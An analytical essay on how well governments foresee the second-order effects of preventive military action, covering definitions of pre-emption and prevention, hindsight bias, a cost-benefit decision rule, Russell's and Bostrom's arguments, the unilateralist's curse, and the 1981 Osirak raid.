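# How well policymakers foresee the second-order effects of drastic preventive action

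## Preventive action and its second-order effects

A government takes preventive action when it uses force, sabotage or forced regime change against a danger it expects later, because it thinks waiting would be worse. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, for fear that Iraq would use it to build a nuclear bomb. The raid destroyed the reactor, but whether it slowed the weapons programme is still in dispute. In *Striking First*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2003) thought it hard to tell whether the raid had held the programme back or spurred it on. Israel's planners could calculate the damage the bombs would do, but they had to guess how Saddam Hussein's government would respond, and nearly every drastic preventive action depends on similar guesses.

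### Preventive and pre-emptive action

Pre-emptive action is action against an attack that a government believes is about to happen. Barnes and Stoll (2007), in *Preemptive and Preventive War*, use a Cold War example to distinguish it from preventive action. If the United States had decoded a Soviet order for a nuclear strike and fired before the Soviet weapons left the ground, that would have been pre-emption. If it had attacked because it expected a Soviet strike some day, and expected that strike to do more damage the longer the United States waited, that would have been prevention.

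The US Defense Department sets different standards of proof for pre-emptive attack and preventive war. According to *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, the official definition of a pre-emptive attack requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent", while a preventive war requires only the belief that war is inevitable and that delay would add to the risk. *Striking First* argues that the first definition is too narrow, because a government that strikes an enemy who will probably attack is acting on the same logic, even if its proof falls short. The two differ in motive, since a government pre-empts in order to strike first rather than second and wages preventive war in order to fight now rather than later.

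The standard example of pre-emption is the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel attacked Egypt and then Syria to forestall an assault by its neighbours. RAND's team calls it arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war of the last century. Betts thinks Israel was right to strike because Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, Arab leaders were talking of war, and Israel was too small to absorb an offensive and recover. He calls the evidence circumstantial, though as good as such evidence ever gets, so the Pentagon's wording, read strictly, would exclude even this war. One of his reasons for supporting the strike follows the logic of prevention, since Israel had to call up its reservists to match Arab numbers and could not keep them from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse.

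The 2003 invasion of Iraq was preventive, although the Bush administration called it pre-emptive. The administration's 2002 National Security Strategy had argued that the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who would not mass armies on a border first. Under RAND's stricter test, the invasion would have been pre-emptive only if Iraq had seemed poised to launch an attack that the United States could not have pre-empted later, and Iraq did not seem poised to do so.

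Some cases are hard to classify as either pre-emptive or preventive. At Osirak, and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the threat lay in the future, but the chance to remove it was closing fast, which created the time pressure of an imminent threat. RAND's team doubts that the label matters much in such cases, though it can affect how others react. International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects a preventive one, which makes a preventive attack more politically damaging for the attacker. Betts knows of no case in which international law stopped a government from starting a war that it thought necessary. But a rule that does little to restrain an attacker may still affect how other governments treat it afterwards.

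In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in military power. He leaves out covert action and warns that looser definitions muddle the study of why wars begin. His definition suits that study, but people also react to sabotage and foreign-backed coups, so forecasting their reactions requires a wider one.

### First-order and second-order effects

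A first-order effect is the result a government wants from its action, such as a destroyed reactor. A second-order effect comes from other people's reactions to the action. Israel's 1956 campaign in the Sinai peninsula followed large Czech arms sales to Egypt. Its first-order effect was the capture of the peninsula, which Israel soon gave up. In Betts's judgement, its second-order effect was an embittered Egypt, whose actions a decade later brought on the Six-Day War. If he is right, that war, the archetype of pre-emption, was partly the result of an earlier preventive war.

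Second-order effects arise from others' reactions to an action, and they can be welcome or unwelcome. Barnes and Stoll note that a strike on a weapons plant might release what the plant contains and kill people nearby. Those deaths would be unwanted, but they would not be a second-order effect because they would not depend on anyone's reaction. Other countries' anger at the deaths would be a second-order effect. An attacker may also hope that its raid will frighten third countries out of weapons programmes. Barnes and Stoll thought it just as possible, after the invasion of Iraq, that such countries would spread their programmes over several hidden and hardened sites.

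The second-order effects that matter most for preventive action are escalation and destabilisation. Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict as each side responds to the other. In 1914 German leaders wanted to fight Russia before it grew too strong. The European powers' war plans all depended on rapid mobilisation, so once one power began to mobilise, the rest had to follow or risk being attacked first, and a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia became a world war. Destabilisation is the weakening of a government, region or set of rules that had kept order. The invasion of Iraq removed the government that had enforced order there, and the occupiers struggled to restore it. Preventive action can also weaken rules. Levy reports the political scientist Scott Silverstone's argument that British leaders decided against force when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland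 in 1936 partly because they feared that even a successful war would leave an unstable and illegitimate peace.

### Why reactions are hard to foresee

The American sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, gives the classic account of why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. The first reason is ignorance, since people lack the facts and often have to act before they can gather them. The second is error, especially the assumption that what worked last time will work again. The third is pressing interest, because people who badly want the immediate result do not look past it. Fixed values have a similar effect on people who feel bound to act on principle whatever follows. Finally, a prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate and workers grow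 poorer, which encouraged workers to organise and so slowed that process.

Better intelligence can reduce ignorance and some kinds of error, but it does little about interest and values, which are strong when a leader has already concluded that a danger is intolerable. Merton's last point also makes warnings hard to check. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, retells a Cold War version of it. According to domino theory, a state that gives way on one issue invites challenges on others. Leaders who believe this will shore up their other commitments after every concession, which prevents the challenges and makes the theory look false. An adviser can look wrong for the same reason when a warning leads the government to take precautions.

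In *From Complex Systems*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that the structure of politics makes second-order effects hard to foresee, apart from any failings of the forecasters. He defines a system as a set of parts connected so that a change in one produces changes in others, and the whole behaves in ways that its parts do not. Quoting the biologist Garrett Hardin, he argues that in a system "we can never do merely one thing." People who set out to kill insects, for example, may also silence the birds. Forecasters also cannot simply add up the effects of separate moves, because the effect of each depends on the others.

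For a government considering an attack, Jervis's most useful point is that an action can change the conditions its planners are counting on. Before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, its leaders could see that Britain's naval presence was shrinking and that many countries supported Argentina's claim. Both observations were correct, but neither held after the invasion, which united British opinion and turned an argument about colonialism into one about the use of force. Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake over Kuwait in 1990. Arab governments had sympathised with his claims and urged American restraint, but he did not allow for how much an invasion would frighten them. Neither seizure was preventive, but a planner who assumes that today's alliances and public moods will survive a preventive strike makes the same error.

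Policymakers can also fail to foresee an adversary's actions because the adversary miscalculates. American officials did not expect Japan to attack Pearl Harbor, or the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba, because they knew that the United States would defeat such moves. Their forecasts failed because the Japanese and Soviet governments had misjudged the United States. Historians have given forecasters little help with this problem. Levy observes that most case studies of preventive war concentrate on the state that strikes and neglect what its target saw and intended.

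Monteiro argues that scholars can still show that a given action is, on average, more likely than not to produce a given result. Some officials have also foreseen particular reactions. Jervis cites William Bundy, a senior official under President Lyndon Johnson, who worried that sending American troops to Vietnam might lead the North to escalate, cause the South Vietnamese army to "let up", and make Vietnamese people see the Americans as they had seen the French. Jervis judges that Bundy was right to worry, but the United States sent the troops anyway.

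### Four questions for judging foresight

Bundy's case shows why "the government knew" is a poor description of anything. Analysts estimate what will happen. Advisers, such as ministers, generals and senior officials, turn estimates into options and recommend one. The leader decides, and has interests that an analyst lacks: Levy points out that elected leaders pay the political price of a war they fight now, while they can leave the costs of delay to their successors. Four questions keep these people and their tasks apart:

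1. Did analysts foresee the effect?
2. Did the leader believe them?
3. Did the government plan for it?
4. Did the people who foresaw it judge its likelihood and size correctly?

Policymakers can foresee a second-order effect and plan for it, yet still misjudge its consequences. In 1917 Germany began to sink merchant ships without restriction in order to starve Britain out of the war. German leaders expected this to bring in the United States. They had a plan of a kind, which was to defeat Britain quickly, and their submarines sank more shipping than they had thought necessary. But they missed the main consequence of American entry. As Jervis explains, the British put up with shortages that would otherwise have broken their will, because they knew that American help was on its way.

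The fourth question is also the hardest to answer from a single case. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asks who could refute someone who put the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s at zero, 7% or 98.6%. Because no such war happened, only an estimate of 100% was certainly wrong. Testing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, requires many forecasts.

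### Hindsight and the attacks that never happened

Fischhoff's own experiments show how knowing the outcome can distort an answer to any of the four questions. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who were told that the British had won put it at 57%. A third group, falsely told that the Gurkhas had won, put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among students who did not know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several stories, and in every one, students who were told an ending rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also interpreted the evidence to fit the ending. Those who believed the British had won gave more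 weight to the detail that British officers had learned caution from their defeats.

When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. He and a colleague had also asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the same people recalled their predictions months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events that then happened.

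Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one success and two failures in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations) among 890 participants. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (0.12) when all its comparisons were pooled. The other failure dates from 2024. Both looked at symptoms of depression and reported their results in almost the same sentence, so they may well share a sample.

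A memo dated before a preventive attack is much better evidence of foresight than a memoir or interview from after it. Warnings from the same office that did not come true also matter, because an analyst who always predicts disaster will appear to have foreseen every disaster that occurs.

A second distortion comes from the attacks that governments considered and dropped. In the early 1950s US Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews and others promoted an attack on the Soviet Union, and in the 1960s American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities. Two of the reasons Barnes and Stoll give for why no president attacked the Soviet Union were forecasts of second-order effects: hostile world opinion and Soviet retaliation against Western Europe. Others, such as a shortage of atomic bombs, did not concern reactions to an attack. In October 1973 Israel decided not to strike Egypt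 first because, according to RAND, the political damage would have outweighed a considerable military advantage.

Attacks that leaders call off leave a thin record, and they are the cases where good foresight is most likely to be missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments consider twenty attacks, fourteen of which would end badly, and that analysts correctly foresee ten of the fourteen. Leaders heed eight of those warnings and call the attacks off. They go ahead with the other twelve, and six of these end badly, two of them after a warning. A historian who studies only the attacks that took place will conclude that analysts foresee a third of the disasters, when they foresaw about 70%.

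The bias can also run the other way. Some of the warnings that stopped an attack must have been false alarms, but nobody can now tell which, because without the attack the warnings were never tested. We can see only what became of the original danger. Stalin died within a few years of the proposals to attack him, and Nixon made a tacit ally of Mao's China. On the other side, people cite Hitler's Germany, which Betts calls the best example imaginable for preventive war. But he adds that no one in 1936 considered another war inevitable, and that overthrowing the Nazis would have left German power and grievances in place.

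## Weighing the case for acting now

Advisers who considered attacking Germany in 1936, or the Soviet Union around 1950, had to compare two uncertain futures. Levy calls the usual case for attacking "better now than later" logic, since a rival that grows stronger can demand more concessions and fight a worse war. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". But Levy points out that doing nothing is also risky, because a government cannot know how far its rival will rise, what the rival will want, or whether diplomacy could satisfy it.

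The argument for acting now has five premises: a danger is coming, it will be very large, action can reduce it, waiting will forfeit the chance to do so, and the side effects of acting will do less harm than the danger. All five are matters of degree, and each faces a serious objection.

### The premises and the objections to them

A forecast of danger usually depends on several uncertain steps. A hostile state, for example, must first get a weapon and then use it. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, the former US Senate staff member Jeffrey Record argues that weapons kill only when someone uses them, and that a state with cities and armies to lose has good reason not to. He noted in 2004 that no "rogue state" had ever used weapons of mass destruction against an enemy able to retaliate in kind. If a rival has a 60% chance of getting the bomb and a 5% chance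 of using it once it has it, the chance of disaster is 3%. A minister who hears only the 60% will badly overestimate the danger. Record admits that nobody can prove deterrence works, since its successes are wars that did not happen, and that it offers little protection against terrorists who have no territory to lose. He also does not rule out preventive war in every circumstance.

Leaders also have trouble judging how large a danger will be. According to Levy, those who cannot tell how strong a rival will become judge it by how fast it is growing. He also cites research in psychology and economics suggesting that people take more risks when they expect to lose, and that distant losses weigh on them more than distant gains. The worst outcome is rarely the only possible one. A rival with a nuclear weapon might only bargain harder, which would be a real loss but a tiny one compared with nuclear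 war. An adviser who combines the probability of harder bargaining with the cost of nuclear war overstates the danger.

Whether a limited strike can reduce the danger depends heavily on how quickly the target can rebuild. Levy argues that if rebuilding takes only a few years, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. If the danger is expected to last thirty years, a raid that delays it by three removes about a tenth of it, unless the attacker uses the delay to reduce the danger further, for example by negotiating or strengthening its defences.

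The main objection to the premise that waiting loses the chance is that a threatened government may be able to rearm, find allies or come to terms instead, and the shift in power may pass. Levy reports that Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s chiefly because British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. That example is a reason not to rely on the objection too easily. The case for attacking is stronger when the alternatives have already failed. After the Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955, Israel's leaders had more reason to attack because they had been unable to get arms from France or the United States.

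Leaving out some of the side effects can easily make them look less serious than the danger. Levy lists many that occur away from the battlefield. Besides weakening international rules, a war may divide the public at home. In a world of several great powers, an attacker that exhausts itself against one rival also becomes more vulnerable to the others.

### The decision rule

Strength in one premise can make up for weakness in another, so an adviser needs a way to combine them. A simple rule is to act if

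r × p × L > C + S

Here p is the probability of the disaster if the government does not act, L is the cost of the disaster, and r is the share of the risk that the action would remove. C is the direct cost of acting, and S is the expected second-order cost. To find S, the adviser lists the possible reactions, multiplies the cost of each by its probability, and adds the results. Welcome reactions count as negative costs.

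Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units, and acting would remove 30% of that risk at a direct cost of 10. The expected benefit of acting is 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 30. Subtracting the direct cost leaves 20, so acting is better than waiting if S, the expected second-order cost, is below 20. If S is exactly 20, the two are equally good.

Now suppose the only reaction that matters is retaliation, which would do 100 units of harm. If the chance of retaliation is 25%, S is 25 and the government should not act, but if the chance is 15%, S is 15 and it should. Two competent analysts could easily differ by that much, and so reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about everything else.

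Errors in the other estimates matter just as much. The table shows the largest S at which acting would still be justified, with L at 1,000 and C at 10.

| Probability of disaster (p) | Action removes 10% of the risk | Action removes 30% | Action removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | never worth it | 5 | 15 |
| 10% | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 15% | 5 | 35 | 65 |

If the disaster is half as likely as the government thinks, the second-order harm that acting can cause and still be worthwhile falls from 20 to 5, and even a 6% chance of retaliation exceeds that limit.

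The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait and decide later. Suppose S is 15, so that acting now yields a net gain of 5. Suppose also that a year of inspections would settle whether the disaster is coming, and that it could not happen within the year. The government would then attack only in the one case in ten where the danger was real. If delay meant that the attack removed only 10% of the risk, it would still save 100 and cost 25 in that case, a gain of 75, which averages 7.5 over all ten cases. Waiting is therefore better than acting now, even though the later attack is only a third as effective. Real inspections settle less than this, and some dangers arrive sooner, but the fear of losing the best chance to act is a weaker reason to act now if the next-best chance comes with better information.

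The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. Much of the second-order harm from an attack falls on people in other countries, so a government that counts only its own losses will find more attacks worthwhile than one that counts everyone's.

### When the stakes are enormous

Arguments for drastic action often rest on the size of L, because almost anything can seem justified if it makes a disaster that would kill hundreds of millions of people less likely. But an attack can also cause a disaster of the same size, for instance by starting a nuclear war. In the example above, the action is justified only if S is at most 20. An equally large disaster would cost 1,000, so the action must add less than 2 percentage points to the chance of one.

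A larger L hardly raises this limit. If L is a million and the direct cost is still 10, the limit is just under 3 points. It can never exceed 3 points, because that is all the risk the action removes (30% of 10%). Once L is large enough to make the direct cost negligible, the decision depends on two small probabilities, the risk the action removes and the risk it adds. An adviser who wants to justify an attack by the size of the danger must be able to say that the attack has less than a 3% chance of causing something just as bad, and few people can estimate such chances that precisely.

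The best-known rule for small chances of huge disasters leaves out this second probability. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), US Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in its response. One defense of the rule is that it corrects for officials who round small chances down to zero. A 1% chance can also justify action if the disaster is large enough. With r at 0.3, C at 10 and no bad reactions, L would have to exceed about 3,300.

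Treating 1% as certainty, however, multiplies the expected benefit by a hundred. In the running example, acting against a 1% danger has an expected benefit of 3, which is less than the direct cost, but the one percent rule would count the benefit as 300. Applying the rule consistently also leads to contradictions. If an attack has a 1% chance of provoking a catastrophe, the government must treat that catastrophe as certain too, and so must not attack.

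### Russell and von Neumann on the Soviet Union

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The philosopher and logician Bertrand Russell believed that once the Soviet Union had them too, there would sooner or later be a war of annihilation, which only a world government with its own armed forces could prevent. He wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

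In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) traces how far this policy depended on predicting the Soviet reaction. In 1947 Russell thought it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. In March 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he still favoured the threat but gave "no opinion" on whether it would work. In a private letter that May he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still endorsed the policy.

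The expected harm of an ultimatum is roughly the chance of refusal multiplied by the harm of the war that follows. Within about a year Russell went from thinking refusal unlikely to expecting it, but his private advice did not change. A single letter is weak evidence of a settled view, especially as his public statements grew more cautious over the same months. Still, the unchanged advice is what one would expect from someone who thought the future war so terrible that the harm done in preventing it hardly mattered.

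Scholars disagree about whether to call Russell's policy preventive war. Perkins calls it a conditional form of preventive war, and sees a moral difference between threatening a war one expects to avoid and threatening a war one expects to fight. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that it was only a threat, meant to prevent war. But he also finds a weakness in the policy, citing the American diplomat George Kennan's 1947 warning that threats could make it too damaging for the Soviet government to yield, even if yielding was the sensible choice. On that view, the ultimatum would have made refusal more likely. Blitz finds no sign that Russell publicly answered Kennan, or even knew his work.

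In a talk in November 1948, Russell gave three alternatives if Soviet aggression continued: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. Perkins points out that Russell left out peaceful coexistence, although he had described something close to it in 1945, when he proposed that the United States keep its monopoly on the bomb for the time being and protect any country that joined an alliance and gave up making its own bombs. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Russell later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. In 1959 he told the BBC that he did not repent of his earlier view, because the Russians would probably have given way.

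The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and build the atomic bomb, attached no conditions to his support for striking first. His obituary in *Life*, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), is the original source for the remark "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark was reported in print after his death, so it is a poor guide to how carefully he had weighed the matter. Later writers have reconstructed his reasoning as a game in which striking first is each side's best move whatever the other does. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, the political scientist Frank Zagare discusses one such writer, who attributed the absence of nuclear war to people not being entirely rational. Zagare replies that a theory that does not fit the facts should be rejected, whether or not it is about rational players.

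The war that both men feared did not come, and Record quotes Betts's verdict that past American arguments for preventive war against the Soviet Union and China "proved terribly wrong". But the absence of war does not show that the danger was small. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that President Kennedy thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war had been between one in three and one in two. One study of near misses estimated that the superpowers had a less than 50% chance of avoiding such a war altogether, while other scholars think the risk was always very low. If the higher estimates of the risk are right, Russell's estimate of p was reasonable, and he was wrong about something else.

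There is some evidence that American officials, too, overrated the danger. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the interviewers concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of retaliation restrained Soviet leaders. However, former officials have reasons to describe their own side as defensive, and much of this evidence concerns the 1960s and 1970s rather than Stalin's last years.

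The American government's rejection of preventive war relied heavily on predictions of second-order effects. NSC-68, the secret April 1950 paper that set out US strategy for the Cold War, predicted that most Americans would probably support a surprise attack once it had begun, but that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. NSC-68 concluded that it would be hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards, and that victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the contest of ideas. Because the attack never took place, nobody can check this forecast.

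### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom extends the case for acting early from rival states to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Someone would do it, and hundreds of cities might be destroyed.

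Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, as he describes it, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no world body can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

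Bostrom argues that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, safety against the worst inventions would require preventive policing, in which a state watches its citizens closely enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors around the clock. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Without such a system, a frightened state might jail anyone with more than a 1% chance of planning to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been lost, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

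Bostrom argues that a government that waited for proof of the danger would act too late. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to use it to kill millions the next, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he accepts that this would make oppression more likely. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A permanent tyranny might be as bad as the disaster the system was meant to prevent, so the limit on added risk applies to policing as well as to bombing.

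Critics mostly dispute the premises of Bostrom's argument. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological progress is not guaranteed. Bostrom had already considered both points. Because one willing person could cause a catastrophe with a powerful enough weapon, he estimates that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He thinks that stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research.

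He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that he has shown it to be true. He also does not conclude that governments should build the system, because he leaves most of the arguments against it out of his analysis. He offers one reason for acting, to be weighed against other considerations, and it would be a mistake to quote him as having weighed them all.

### When the rival may be hiding its programme

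In the decision rule, p depends partly on whether a rival expects to be attacked, because that expectation affects its decision to build a weapon. Intelligence services therefore can't estimate p as a fixed fact about the world. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) model this as a game between a state that may arm and a stronger one that may attack to stop it.

If the stronger state can see everything its rival does, there is no war, because the rival knows that starting a weapons programme would bring an attack and so does not start one. This holds as long as the war would harm the stronger state less than the rival's weapon would, since otherwise the threat is not credible. But if the rival can arm in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished, the stronger state, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

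A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the rival's bomb would do the stronger state 100 units of harm, and a war certain to prevent it would do 30. The stronger state has no information about what the rival is doing. If the rival never armed, the stronger state would never attack, so the rival could safely arm. If the rival always armed, the stronger state would always attack, and the rival's spending would be wasted. The only stable pattern is for each side to be unpredictable. The rival arms 30% of the time, which leaves the stronger state undecided because a 30% chance of 100 units of harm is as bad as the war. When the stronger state does attack, there is a 70% chance that the rival was not arming.

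A lower cost of war makes this worse. If war costs only 10, the rival arms just 10% of the time, and 90% of the attacks hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro find in their fuller model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to strike a state that has no programme. They illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Real governments have some information and do not calculate this neatly, so the percentages are not predictions. But an adviser can draw two lessons from the model. If military action would be powerful and bring few losses for the attacker, that is a reason to suspect that a rational rival has not armed, and so to lower p. Anything that lets a rival prove its innocence, such as inspections, reduces the chance of war even if the inspectors never find a weapon.

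### When several governments could act

Even a government that follows the decision rule faithfully may be the wrong one to act on it. Suppose five states could each attack the same weapons programme, that attacking would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one attacks.

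When several governments can each decide alone to attack, the one that does is likely to be the one with the most alarming estimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives this problem its name. It arises even if everyone wants the same thing and nobody is reckless, because the decision falls to whoever makes the largest error. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

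The calculation assumes that the five states make their errors independently. If they all relied on the same faulty report, they would be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken attack would stay at 10%. Allies that share intelligence fall between these two cases. If their errors are independent, each state would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake to about 2% to keep the overall chance at 10%.

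Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each party gives weight to the others' judgement and holds back from acting alone. If the five states attacked only when at least three agreed, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall below 1%. But they would also sometimes fail to attack when they should, which is a serious drawback when the danger is catastrophic. If an attack were needed, and each state had a 60% chance of seeing this, at least one would act 99% of the time, but three or more would agree only 68% of the time.

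History does not settle which error is worse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without others' consent, and notes that the three philosophers concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle. An adviser can take the curse into account without adopting the principle. If other governments with the same evidence, the same means and as much to lose have decided not to attack, their restraint is evidence about the danger. The adviser should ask what those governments know, and lower p unless there is a good answer.

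## Estimating whether an attack stops a weapons programme

In the decision rule, r is the share of the risk that an attack would remove. For a weapons programme, r depends on how long the damage delays the weapon and on how the target reacts. Its leaders may give up the project, or they may spend more on it, hide it and expel the inspectors, which can make the weapon more likely than it was before the attack.

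Most arguments about whether an attack stops a weapons programme refer to the 1981 raid on Osirak. American and Israeli officials considering a strike on Iran in late 2004 cited it as a success, and even sceptics mostly assumed it had been one.

### The raid on Osirak

Iraq's nuclear programme lagged until Saddam Hussein took charge of the country's atomic energy committee in 1973, according to *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), an essay from the American think tank FPRI. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) reports that Iraq then asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. That September Saddam publicly called the purchase the "first actual step" towards an Arab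 atomic weapon.

*Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford 2004), a US Air Force officer's thesis that draws on interviews in Israel, describes seven years of Israeli diplomacy and overt and covert action before the bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the reactor cores awaiting shipment. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started up.

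Shortly after the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam would otherwise have made "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes the speech as an example of how threatened the Israeli government felt. Begin was also forecasting what Iraq would have done if left alone, and the case for the raid depends on that forecast.

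Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made each year differed enormously. The table lists those Reiter collects and adds how long the reactor would have taken, at each rate, to make 5 kilograms, the least that even a very sophisticated bomb would need.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
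| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Reiter considers Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued. At the other extreme, the US Congressional Research Service estimated shortly after the raid that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to accumulate enough material for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection.

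Reiter doubts that Iraq could have secretly made plutonium for a bomb at the Osirak reactor. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bound it not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). French technicians worked at the reactor all the time. To make plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which only France supplied, and France could have stopped deliveries as soon as it noticed.

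Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors away for months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and could use the war with Iran as an excuse to black out the cameras. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site during that time and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel. His argument is strong on Osirak itself but weaker on what Iraq would have done next, because a government that could not cheat at an inspected reactor had good reason to build a secret one.

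### What Iraq did next

Saddam had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, his leading nuclear physicist, in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Three months after the raid, he brought Jafar back to the programme, and later put him in charge of it. According to Reiter's sources, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

Iraq also hid its weapons programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their factories. With the reactor gone, Iraq turned from plutonium to enriched uranium, mainly through gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the type that can fuel a bomb.

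When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year by 1997. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

People who credit the raid with delaying Iraq's programme point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed a delay of as much as 15 years. Ford credits the strike with a delay of at least five to ten years, though he too thinks it may have reinforced Iraq's desire for the weapon. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder technical route, and that without the raid the money spent on enrichment could have paid for secret plutonium reactors.

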